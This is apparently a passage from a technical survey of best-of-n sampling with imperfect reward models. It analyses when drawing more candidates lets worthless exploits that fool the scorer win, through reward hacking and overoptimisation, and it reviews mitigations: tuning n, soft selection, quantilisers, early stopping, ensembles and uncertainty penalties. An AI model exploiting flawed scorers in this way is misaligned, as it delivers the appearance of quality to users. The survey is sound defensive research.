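| "Reward grokking" | 0.5 for the lowest 90%, 0 for the next 9.9%, 1 for the top 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
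| Immediate decline | falls evenly from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The second row is the exploit example again. The third could occur with a judge that favours a confident tone, so confident wrong answers score higher than cautious answers, and only a rare complete proof scores higher than both. An operator who tried 20 candidates would probably give up on the score, although it works with 1,000.

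Despite its heading, the theorem allows for imperfect scores that never do harm, because true quality turns at most once as n grows and may not turn at all. The score in the first row is far from perfect, yet more candidates never hurt. The same is true of a score with independent, normally distributed noise, and of a pass-or-fail test for code, as long as programs that pass the test are correct more often than programs that fail it. For very large n, the outcome depends on whether average quality is still rising at the very top of the score's scale.

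The theorem is also too broad as stated. Khalaf and colleagues assume only that true quality is bounded, but the argument above needs average quality to change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. Their proof applies a result about sign changes to a function that varies with n, which that result does not allow.

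In practice, then, the measured curve may turn again after a peak. This matters for HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for searching for the best setting, because it assumes that the curve turns only once.

They also give a rule for predicting the shape from the slope of quality at the two ends of the scale. The slope at the top determines the direction for very large n, but with few candidates the direction can differ from what the slope at the bottom suggests. Suppose quality rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0. The rule predicts that expected quality will rise and then fall as n grows, but it already drops from 0.50 to 0.37 when n goes from 1 to 2.

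When results are averaged over prompts, the argument applies to the average of r(u). Selection may therefore do harm on some prompts from the second candidate onwards, even if the average curve has one smooth peak. This is another reason to look at individual prompts too.

Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell as more samples were drawn. They add that if a proxy is negatively related to true quality throughout, the best choice is not to select at all. In a separate test, they used the true score as the proxy but reversed the relation between the two among the highest-scoring answers. True quality again rose and then fell, even though the proxy was exact for most answers.

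### Right and wrong answers in competition

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a more concrete explanation of the curve's shape for problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds on these problems only if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. With many candidates, both answers come from the upper tails of their score distributions, so success depends on how those tails compare.

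Suppose that the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m normal draws lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. If we ignore for now what share of the answers is right, the highest scores among n candidates are approximately

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) for right answers, and

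μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n) for wrong answers.

As the number of candidates n grows, the result of selection depends less on the mean scores of right and wrong answers and more on the standard deviations of those scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, drawing more candidates raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. Accuracy falls to zero as n grows without limit, even though a random right answer still outscores a random wrong one more than half the time.

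The two highest scores are level when √(2 log n) equals (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), that is, when n equals

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If they differ by 0.125, n* is e³², or about 79 trillion, which is too many candidates to draw in practice. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations therefore change n* enormously.

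Yano and colleagues say that n* is a crossover scale, not the n with the highest accuracy. The two are close in their simulations but can be far apart. Suppose that half of all answers are right, the mean scores of right and wrong answers are 1 apart, and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy peaks at about 65% with around 5 candidates, close to n* = 7. If their standard deviation is 1.25, accuracy peaks at about 74% with around 30 candidates and falls to about 63% at n* = 3,000, a hundred times as many candidates.

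Accuracy peaks this early because the share of right answers is highest below the top of the scale. In the second case it is highest at about the 97th percentile of all scores, and with 30 candidates the winner typically comes from around there. It takes far more candidates for the highest score among wrong answers to catch up with the highest among right answers. With normal scores, the share of right answers changes direction at most once along the scale, so accuracy also changes direction at most once as more candidates are drawn.

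The formula for n* also leaves out the share of answers that are right. Yano and colleagues' corrected equation compares the highest score among np right answers with the highest among n(1 − p) wrong ones, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. If only 10% of answers are right, this equation has no solution in either of the two cases above, because the highest-scoring wrong answer is ahead at every n. Selection still helps at first, because a second candidate raises accuracy whenever a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In these cases it does so more than 70% of the time.

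That condition for the second candidate and the comparison of the tails together give the same four shapes as before. For example, if wrong answers score higher on average but right answers' scores vary more, accuracy first falls and eventually rises towards 100%.

Even when the probability of selecting a right answer approaches 1 as n grows, it can do so slowly. With a perfect verifier, selection fails only if no candidate is right, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed and vary more among right answers than wrong ones, the failure probability falls only roughly as a power of n. Calculations that assume a perfect verifier can therefore greatly overstate how often selection from many candidates will succeed.

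To see how often real scores meet the conditions for hacking, the researchers sampled 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics and programming, and scored them with six highly ranked reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores often varied more. The main exception was a reward model with 4 billion parameters. As n grew, accuracy often levelled off or declined, while the chance that the set contained a right answer kept rising.

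This suggests that the conditions for hacking are common among good recent reward models, at least for problems with checkable answers. However, the normal distribution only approximates the real scores and is least reliable in the extreme tails, which matter most here. An operator also can't see which answers are right, so they must estimate the two distributions from the scores alone, as Yano and colleagues do in a rule for stopping early.

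### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. Such values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of personal wealth. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this difference can determine whether strong selection works. They assume that the proxy score is true quality plus an error independent of quality, accept only outputs that score above a threshold, and raise that threshold without limit.

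If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the accepted outputs returns to the generator's average. The precise condition on the errors is that the sum of two errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does. This happens when a large sum almost always comes from one huge error rather than two moderately large ones. An extremely high score is then almost always due to a huge error, so it is no evidence of the output's quality.

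The opposite happens if the errors have such light tails that an error above a high level almost never exceeds it by another full point, as with normal errors. A very high score is then hard to reach through error alone, so if quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit.

These theorems are about outputs that score above a threshold, but the conclusions also hold for best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that score higher. The runner-up's score therefore acts as the threshold, and it rises without limit as n grows.

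The exploits in the opening example are worthless. If the scoring errors were instead independent of quality, the exploits would be of average quality. Expected quality with 1,000 candidates would then be 0.68 instead of 0.37, and with more candidates it would fall towards 0.50, the expected quality of a single draw, instead of towards 0.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random token strings also looked normal with the smaller model, but were ambiguous with Starling. They then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would practically never have produced it.

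They take this as a sign that these models' errors probably have light tails too, although they measured only the scores. Both models are old, and scores from other sources could behave differently.

Squeezing scores into a limited range doesn't change which candidate best-of-n selects if their order stays the same. Capping scores at some maximum does change the selection, because all candidates at or above the cap are then tied.

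The favourable theorem requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone do not make a score safe. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate the independence assumption. In the competition between right and wrong answers, both score distributions were normal, but accuracy still fell towards zero because scores varied more for wrong answers than for right ones.

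## Setting the number of samples and the sharpness of selection

The best number of candidates, n, depends on the generator, the score and the prompts, so an operator has to measure it. A single pool of graded outputs gives an estimate for every n at once, so the operator doesn't have to run best-of-n repeatedly at each n and grade the winners.

### Estimating the curve from one graded pool

Draw M outputs for a prompt, score them, have trusted judges grade them all, and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Now imagine running best-of-n on n outputs taken at random from this pool. The i-th lowest wins if it is in the set and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, this is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(M, n) possible sets. The estimate of true quality at n is therefore an average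 of the grades in which the i-th lowest output has the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n).

The estimate is correct on average for any n up to M, because any n of M independent draws are themselves n independent draws. Outputs with tied scores should share their weights equally.

In this invented example, six outputs, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have grades of 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 30. The table shows the weight of each grade.

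| n | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 30 | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 53 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 6/20 | 10/20 | 57 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 10/15 | 49 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

Quality seems to peak at n = 2, but the decline after that comes entirely from one grade, the 30 given to the top-scoring output. If that grade had been 95, the estimate would rise all the way to n = 6. The top-scoring output has a weight of n/M, so the estimate depends more on that single grade as n approaches M.

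A weighted average with weights w is about as precise as a plain average of 1/Σw² grades. Once n is above ten or so, this number is roughly 2M/n − 1, where M is the number of graded outputs. With 400 graded outputs, it is about 75 at n = 10, 7 at n = 100, 3 at n = 200 and 1 at n = 400. If the grades have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate for one prompt at n = 100 has a standard error of about 9 points. Averaging over 50 prompts reduces this to a little over 1 point, not counting the differences between prompts. The curve looks smooth even when the estimates are inaccurate, because estimates for neighbouring values of n use almost the same outputs.

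At n = 50, the top-scoring tenth of a pool of 400 carries more than 99% of the weight, so judges can grade all of that tenth and only a random sample of the rest.

The same pool can also be used to evaluate other selection rules. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that best-of-n and most other alignment methods reweight the generator's outputs by some function that never decreases as the score rises. A different rule can therefore be evaluated by changing the weights, without grading the samples again.

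### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses the same kind of data to solve directly for the n at which the curve turns:

1. Collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a trusted grade.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Write down the slope of expected quality as n changes and set it to zero. With r(u) for the average quality at percentile u, the condition is ∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.
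4. Replace the integral with a sum over the graded outputs, find the n that solves it by bisection or a similar method, and round to the nearest whole number.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the threshold u = e^(−1/n) and negative below it, so a small increase in n moves probability from outputs below the threshold to those above. The threshold is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. At the turning point in n, the quality gained from outputs above the threshold equals the quality lost from those below.

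Khalaf and colleagues check the method on a toy case in which quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum, near the 92nd percentile, is 1. Expected quality under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √(12 × 13) ≈ 12.5, and 12 and 13 candidates do equally well. Expected quality is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at the peak and 0.32 at n = 80.

For plain best-of-n, there seems to be little reason to prefer HedgeTune to the pool estimate. The condition in step 3 holds at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so the solver may return the wrong turning point. The equation can also give an n larger than the number of graded outputs, where there is no real evidence. Plotting the whole curve reveals both problems.

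Both methods need trusted grades. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge, or from a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every request. They describe the tuning as a one-time calibration. It requires only the scores, not access to the generator's internals. With several prompts, the operator should compute the step 2 percentiles separately for each prompt.

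How well the chosen n works depends on how closely the calibration prompts match those in use. In the earlier example, worthless exploits always get the top score. If they make up one output in 10,000 on the calibration prompts, the best n is about 100. If they make up one in 100 on the prompts in use, 100 candidates give an expected quality of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.50 of a single draw, while 10 candidates would have given 0.82. The opposite mistake loses much less quality. An operator who calibrates on prompts with the higher exploit rate and chooses 10 gets 0.91 instead of 0.98 on prompts with the lower rate. When the prompts may change, an n well below the estimated peak is a better choice.

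### Soft best-of-n

Instead of always returning the top candidate, one can pick at random and favour the higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced this rule. In the notation of Khalaf and colleagues, the candidate with score sᵢ wins with probability

e^(λsᵢ) / (e^(λs₁) + … + e^(λsₙ)).

The number λ, called the inverse temperature, sets how sharp the selection is. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. (The original paper uses λ for the temperature itself, so there a small λ means sharp selection.)

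Suppose five candidates score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first is an exploit.

| Score | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (exploit) | 20% | 48% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 29% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Best-of-5 would return the exploit every time. If the exploit is worth nothing and the other candidates are worth their scores, soft selection with λ = 5 has an expected quality of 0.43 instead of 0. But if the top candidate is genuine and worth 1.0, soft selection's expected quality is 0.91, compared with 1.0 for best-of-5. In sets like this one, λ = 5 is better than best-of-5 only when the score is very bad, with exploits making up more than about 18% of top-scoring candidates.

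Unlike best-of-n, soft selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the exploit in the example scored 10 instead of 1.0, it would be selected almost every time at λ = 5. Soft selection therefore doesn't protect against exploits with huge scores unless the operator first converts scores to percentiles.

When scores are percentiles, a fixed λ also limits the effect of drawing more candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, as n grows, the distribution of selected outputs approaches the generator's distribution with each output weighted by e^(λs). At λ = 20, this limit is about as selective as best-of-19, and no output becomes more than about 20 times as likely as under the generator, even with 10,000 candidates.

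HedgeTune has a version for soft selection. With n fixed, raising λ favours high percentiles more, which stops improving quality when the covariance between quality and percentile under the selection probabilities, averaged over sets of candidates, is zero. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't cover this rule and that simple estimates can be numerically unstable. Trying a few dozen values of λ on the graded pool is probably safer.

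### A random number of candidates

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, still picks the highest-scoring candidate but makes n random. For each request, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and uses the result as n. With μ = 30, the average is 31 candidates, and most requests use between 20 and 42.

In their conference slides, Khalaf and colleagues attribute the gain to better control. In best-of-n, n must be a whole number, so the KL divergence jumps from 0 at n = 1 to 0.19 nats at n = 2. Soft best-of-n has two settings, while Best-of-Poisson has one, which can take any positive value. For a given average proxy percentile, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest any method could achieve.

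Best-of-Poisson has only a small advantage over ordinary best-of-n, which by the same formulas is within about 0.02 nats of the optimum, and closer still for large n. Someone who wants a setting between n = 1 and n = 2 can choose randomly between the two for each request, which comes within 0.001 nats. Because Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a varying n, its expected true quality is an average of points on the best-of-n curve and cannot exceed that curve's peak. It is worth considering for keeping the divergence under a fixed limit, but not for getting better outputs.

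### How the tuned rules performed

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three rules in two settings. In one, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers artificially reversed the score for the top 5% to 20% of summaries. They used a single prompt so that all the scores would be comparable. They measured how often the selected summary's true score beat a random summary's by at least 10%.

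With the top 5% reversed, soft selection with a tuned λ did about 10% better than best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards. Both rules were compared at the same n, and best-of-n had probably passed its peak by then. Drawing fewer candidates could have avoided much of the loss.

The other setting used the trained proxies described earlier, with 12,600 answers per prompt. To imitate disagreement among annotators, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels in half of the conditions, and they repeated every training run with four random seeds. Where true quality rose and then fell, they could find the best n for best-of-n and the best μ for Best-of-Poisson. Soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak quality but no higher, and its advantage was that quality did not fall at large n. They add that an ordinary search over settings also finds a good one. In later tests on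 MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, they report that tuning reduced hacking even with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which ranks the generator's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f, say the top 5%. It ignores differences among the scores within that fraction.

Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction f of outputs makes no output more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the generator. For any kind of harm, the expected harm from a selected output is therefore at most 1/f times that from an ordinary one, however bad the score is. For example, if one ordinary output in 100,000 is dangerous, at most one in 5,000 is dangerous after selection from the top 5%. This bound doesn't ensure that selection does any good, and it is of little use if ordinary outputs are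 often harmful.

Best-of-n has a guarantee of the same kind, with n in place of 1/f. Best-of-20 and a quantiliser with f = 5% therefore have the same limit on harm, but the quantiliser's outputs average the 97.5th percentile of the proxy score, compared with the 95th for best-of-20.

Another advantage of quantilisers follows from the class of rules in *BoNBoN*. Any rule that never favours a lower-scoring output over a higher-scoring one is equivalent to choosing the size of a top fraction at random and then picking at random within that fraction. Its expected quality is therefore an average over quantilisers, so for any given prompt at least one quantiliser does as well or better. In the toy case with quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u), for example, a random pick from the top 13.5% has an expected quality of 0.80, while best-of-n never gets above 0.68.

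But finding where the top 5% begins for a new prompt requires many candidates. One can approximate this by drawing n candidates and picking at random among the top k, which makes no output more than n/k times as likely as it is under the model. In the example where one output in 1,000 is a worthless exploit, picking among the top 3 of 64 gives an expected quality of 0.95, and about 2% of users get an exploit. With best-of-64, expected quality is 0.92 and 6% get an exploit. But best-of-31 gives 0.94 and 3% with half the computation, so here the improvement over a well-chosen n is small. One can use the graded pool to check whether it is larger for a particular score.

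### Stopping early without grades

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no grades at all, for problems whose answers are right or wrong. It treats the scores for one problem as a mixture of two normal distributions and works while the candidates are being drawn:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers and the one with the lower mean as the wrong answers.
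3. If the wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, calculate the crossover scale n* from the two means and standard deviations.
4. Stop if the number of candidates drawn has reached n*. Otherwise draw another and repeat, up to the planned budget.
5. Return the highest-scoring candidate so far.

The minimum of 32 is there because the formula for n* relies on an approximation that is poor for small sets.

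The stopping point varies widely between reward models. Yano and colleagues report average means and variances for a Llama generator on school-level mathematics. With these values, the formula gives an n* of about 20 for the reward model RAMO, so the rule would stop at the minimum. It gives about 125 for Skywork-Qwen3-8B, and for Skywork-Llama-8B n* is so large that the rule would never stop.

With a budget of 8,192 candidates, the rule reduced sampling by 21% to 32% for four reward models, while overall accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. It did less to prevent hacking. On the problems where hacking occurred, accuracy with the smallest Skywork model was 3.7% without early stopping and 7.9% with it, but it had been 15.8% with just 32 candidates. The other three models showed the same pattern. In these cases the rule stops too late, if it stops at all, as expected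 when n* can be far above the best n. But a fixed limit of 32 gave accuracy 3 to 6 points lower than the full budget over all problems.

The fit can mislead the stopping rule. In 11% of cases, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones, so the rule swapped the two groups. If the wrong answers' scores also vary more, the rule never stops, and the operator gets ordinary best-of-n where it only does harm. If the right answers' scores vary more, accuracy would eventually recover with more candidates, but the rule may stop before then. Yano and colleagues found this second combination in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 71% where the conditions for stopping were present. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1.0 reduced these figures to 0.4% and 57%. But reward models use very different scales. Right and wrong answers from the same generator on the MATH problem set were about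 1 point apart under RAMO and 7 points apart under Skywork-Llama-8B, so a minimum difference of 1.0 is strict under RAMO but has almost no effect under Skywork-Llama-8B.

The two groups may also have nothing to do with correctness. If a generator sometimes answers in one line and sometimes shows full working, the fit may separate short answers from long ones. If every answer is wrong, the fit will still produce a "right" group. If only a tenth of the answers are right, 32 candidates contain about three of them, far too few to estimate a standard deviation. The scores are also not reliably normal. For a Pythia generator on the MATH problems, the scores of wrong answers passed a normality test on 45% of problems under Skywork-Llama-8B and on only 9% under Skywork-Qwen3-8B, although such tests reject even small departures from normality when there are thousands of answers.

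### Choosing with many, few or no trusted grades

When trusted grades are plentiful, for example because a larger test suite or a slower judge can supply them automatically, the pool estimate is the best option. The first step is to grade a few hundred outputs on each of at least 50 prompts like those in use, and to plot the curve for each prompt as well as the average. The next is to choose an n somewhat below the peak, where the curve is usually almost flat. The winner's curse also inflates the peak of an estimated curve, so its height should be measured on a second group of prompts. The same grades can show whether picking among the top few candidates does better.

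A couple of hundred grades are too few to locate a peak but enough to compare a few settings. For example, one can draw 64 candidates for each of 50 prompts and grade the winners among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. That takes at most 200 grades, and usually fewer because the same candidate often wins more than once. If the difference between two winners on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 4 points. Only an average difference of 8 points or more would then be convincing, and if the difference is smaller, the smaller n is the safer choice.

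A few grades may also be enough to adjust how much the system relies on the score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines generative models and reward models in a weighted ensemble and tunes the weights on a small set of trusted or checkable samples. The tuned ensemble kept improving as more samples were drawn and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models.

Without any grades, the case for a small n is strong. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 candidates is 1.77 standard deviations above the average and the best of 64 is 2.34, so 16 candidates give about three-quarters of the gain in score for a quarter of the computation. Selection can also make unacceptable outputs at most n times as common, however the score ranks the candidates. If the operator believes that about one ordinary output in 1,000 is unacceptable and can tolerate one in 50, then n should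 be at most 20. For problems with right and wrong answers, the rule of Yano and colleagues can save further computation, but it shouldn't replace this limit.

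## Discounting scores that are uncertain

Drawing fewer candidates or selecting less sharply limits the damage from a bad score, but it treats every score as equally reliable. Pessimism takes account of how doubtful each score is and ranks the candidates by

score − c × uncertainty,

where c is a number that the operator chooses. Suppose one candidate scores 9 with an uncertainty of 4, and another scores 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With c = 1, their discounted scores are 5 and 7.5, so the second candidate wins. With c below about 0.29, the first would still win.

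The winner's curse is one reason to discount uncertain scores. Suppose quality is normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the uncertainties are the standard deviations of normal errors. Then we should expect only 20% of the first candidate's lead over the average to be real, compared with 94% of the second's. The best estimates of their quality are 6.6 and 7.9, so even a risk-neutral operator should choose the second.

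Another argument for discounting requires no assumption about distributions. Suppose that c = 1 and every score is within its stated uncertainty of the candidate's true quality. The winner is then at least as good as its discounted score, which is at least as high as the discounted score of the truly best candidate. The loss in quality from choosing the winner over the best candidate is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best candidate, however much the score overrates the exploits. With ordinary best-of-n, the loss also depends on the uncertainty about the winner.

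Both arguments hold only if the uncertainty estimates are roughly right and differ between candidates for the same prompt. If the estimates are all equal, subtracting them from the scores doesn't change the ranking.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of scorers that estimate the same thing, and their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The worst-case rule takes the minimum over estimates of the same quantity, rather than over different criteria such as safety and correctness.

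In this invented example, five reward models score three candidates:

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overrated by one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6.0 | 4 | −2.0 |
| B, a sound answer | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 5 | 5.3 |
| C, overrated by all five | 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8.4 | 8 | 8.3 |

Between A and B, the mean selects A and the other two rules select B. If C is in the set, all three rules select C.

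Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 candidates. Each of their ensembles had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With reward models of 44 million parameters, the worst-case and variance rules showed no decline in gold score up to 12,500 candidates, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 candidates, selection by an ensemble gave gold scores up to about 30% higher than selection by a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Where the single model had already passed its peak, a smaller n would have recovered part of the difference. Four or five members were enough, and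 most reasonable values of c worked well.

Results with human preference data were less favourable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

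The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. A larger reward model gave the Reddit summaries selected by a single reward model a higher score than the generator's ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. Because the larger model was trained on the same preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with a separate language model as judge, and the ensembles' choices again did better.

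Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the combining rules, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. This seems to conflict with what Coste and colleagues found about the mean, but Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64 candidates and added no label noise. At small n, an operator may gain more from using varied ensemble members than from combining their scores cautiously.

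The arbitrary constants in reward-model scores can spoil some of these rules. If one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points too low, the worst-case rule uses only that model's scores. Ranking by the mean is unaffected, because every candidate's average shifts by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by training the reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison near zero. An operator using models trained by someone else can subtract each model's average over the candidate set from its scores, and rescale the scores if the models use different ranges.

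### Why shared errors survive

Candidate C wins because the five models agree about it, but models can agree because they share the same error. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and each model's error also has a variance of 1, half of which is common to all the models. Averaging five models reduces the error variance only to 0.6, because the common half doesn't average out. The share of the winner's lead that comes from real quality rises from 50% to 63%, and adding more models could never raise it above 67%. A penalty on disagreement can't detect the common half either, because that half doesn't make the models disagree.

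Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that ensemble members shared when they used ensembles of scorers to train generators by reinforcement learning. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, the individual members preferred the same change.

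Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the training data, but not for outputs far from those data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. These failures would be milder in best-of-n, which moves much less far from the generator's ordinary outputs than reinforcement learning does. Even so, best-of-n selects an exploit that all the members overrate whenever one is among the candidates.

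This may also explain why the earlier results looked better. Human annotators who like lists or long answers teach every model the same preference, but Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which does not.

Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation as scoring with one, and later work has mostly tried to reduce that. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with a single model that has three output layers, and reached a similar gold score in reinforcement learning. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small set of added parameters resisted hacking better than ensembles with separate output layers. Other researchers average the parameters of several reward models into one model, which takes no more computation to run than a single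 reward model but leaves no disagreement to measure.

All these designs save money by sharing most of a network. Their members probably also share more errors, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining. Combining existing reward models from different developers is also cheap, but models trained on the same preference data can still have the same biases.

### Caution

Uncertainty can also come from a single reward model, if one can tell which outputs are unlike those it scores reliably. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique from reinforcement learning that gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their method, caution, turns the bonus into a penalty:

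1. Sample answers from the generator to a set of training prompts. No grades are necessary.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record its features, meaning the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each answer.
3. Train a second, smaller network (the predictor) to reproduce those features from the prompt and the answer.
4. At selection, measure the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features of each candidate. The predictor has learned only from typical answers, so a large distance suggests an unusual one.
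5. Put the scores and the distances on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the distance from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The extra computation per candidate is of the same order as scoring it with the reward model.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST, a small open model, as the reward model. They trained the predictor on answers to problems from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school-level mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

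| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

At 512 candidates, caution raised GSM8K accuracy by almost 10 points. An operator who had already found the best n for the reward model would have gained only 3.3 points from caution, which is the fairer measure of its benefit. Accuracy with caution still fell from 82.6% to 81.1% in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it rises steadily with n. The decline was much smaller than without caution.

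On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone did better than the combination. Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the reward model's score and returns whichever candidate looks most typical. If that works better, the reward model's scores are making selection worse on those tasks, and discounting them only reduces the harm. On BigBench-Hard, 1.7% of the answers selected by the reward model were correct, so its highest scores evidently went to wrong answers. Replacing the score is more useful in such cases than discounting it, so it is worth testing the penalty alone whenever one tests the combination.

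Even on GSM8K, the best mixture gave the caution penalty four times as much weight as the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only the penalty). With 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1.

Two of the paper's examples suggest what the penalty detects. In a problem about laundry, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 candidates to a long, step-by-step answer that made an error halfway through and ignored the required format for the final number. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th place. In another problem, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring answers that follow the format, so it would be useful to compare the penalty with a simple rule that discards badly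 formatted answers.

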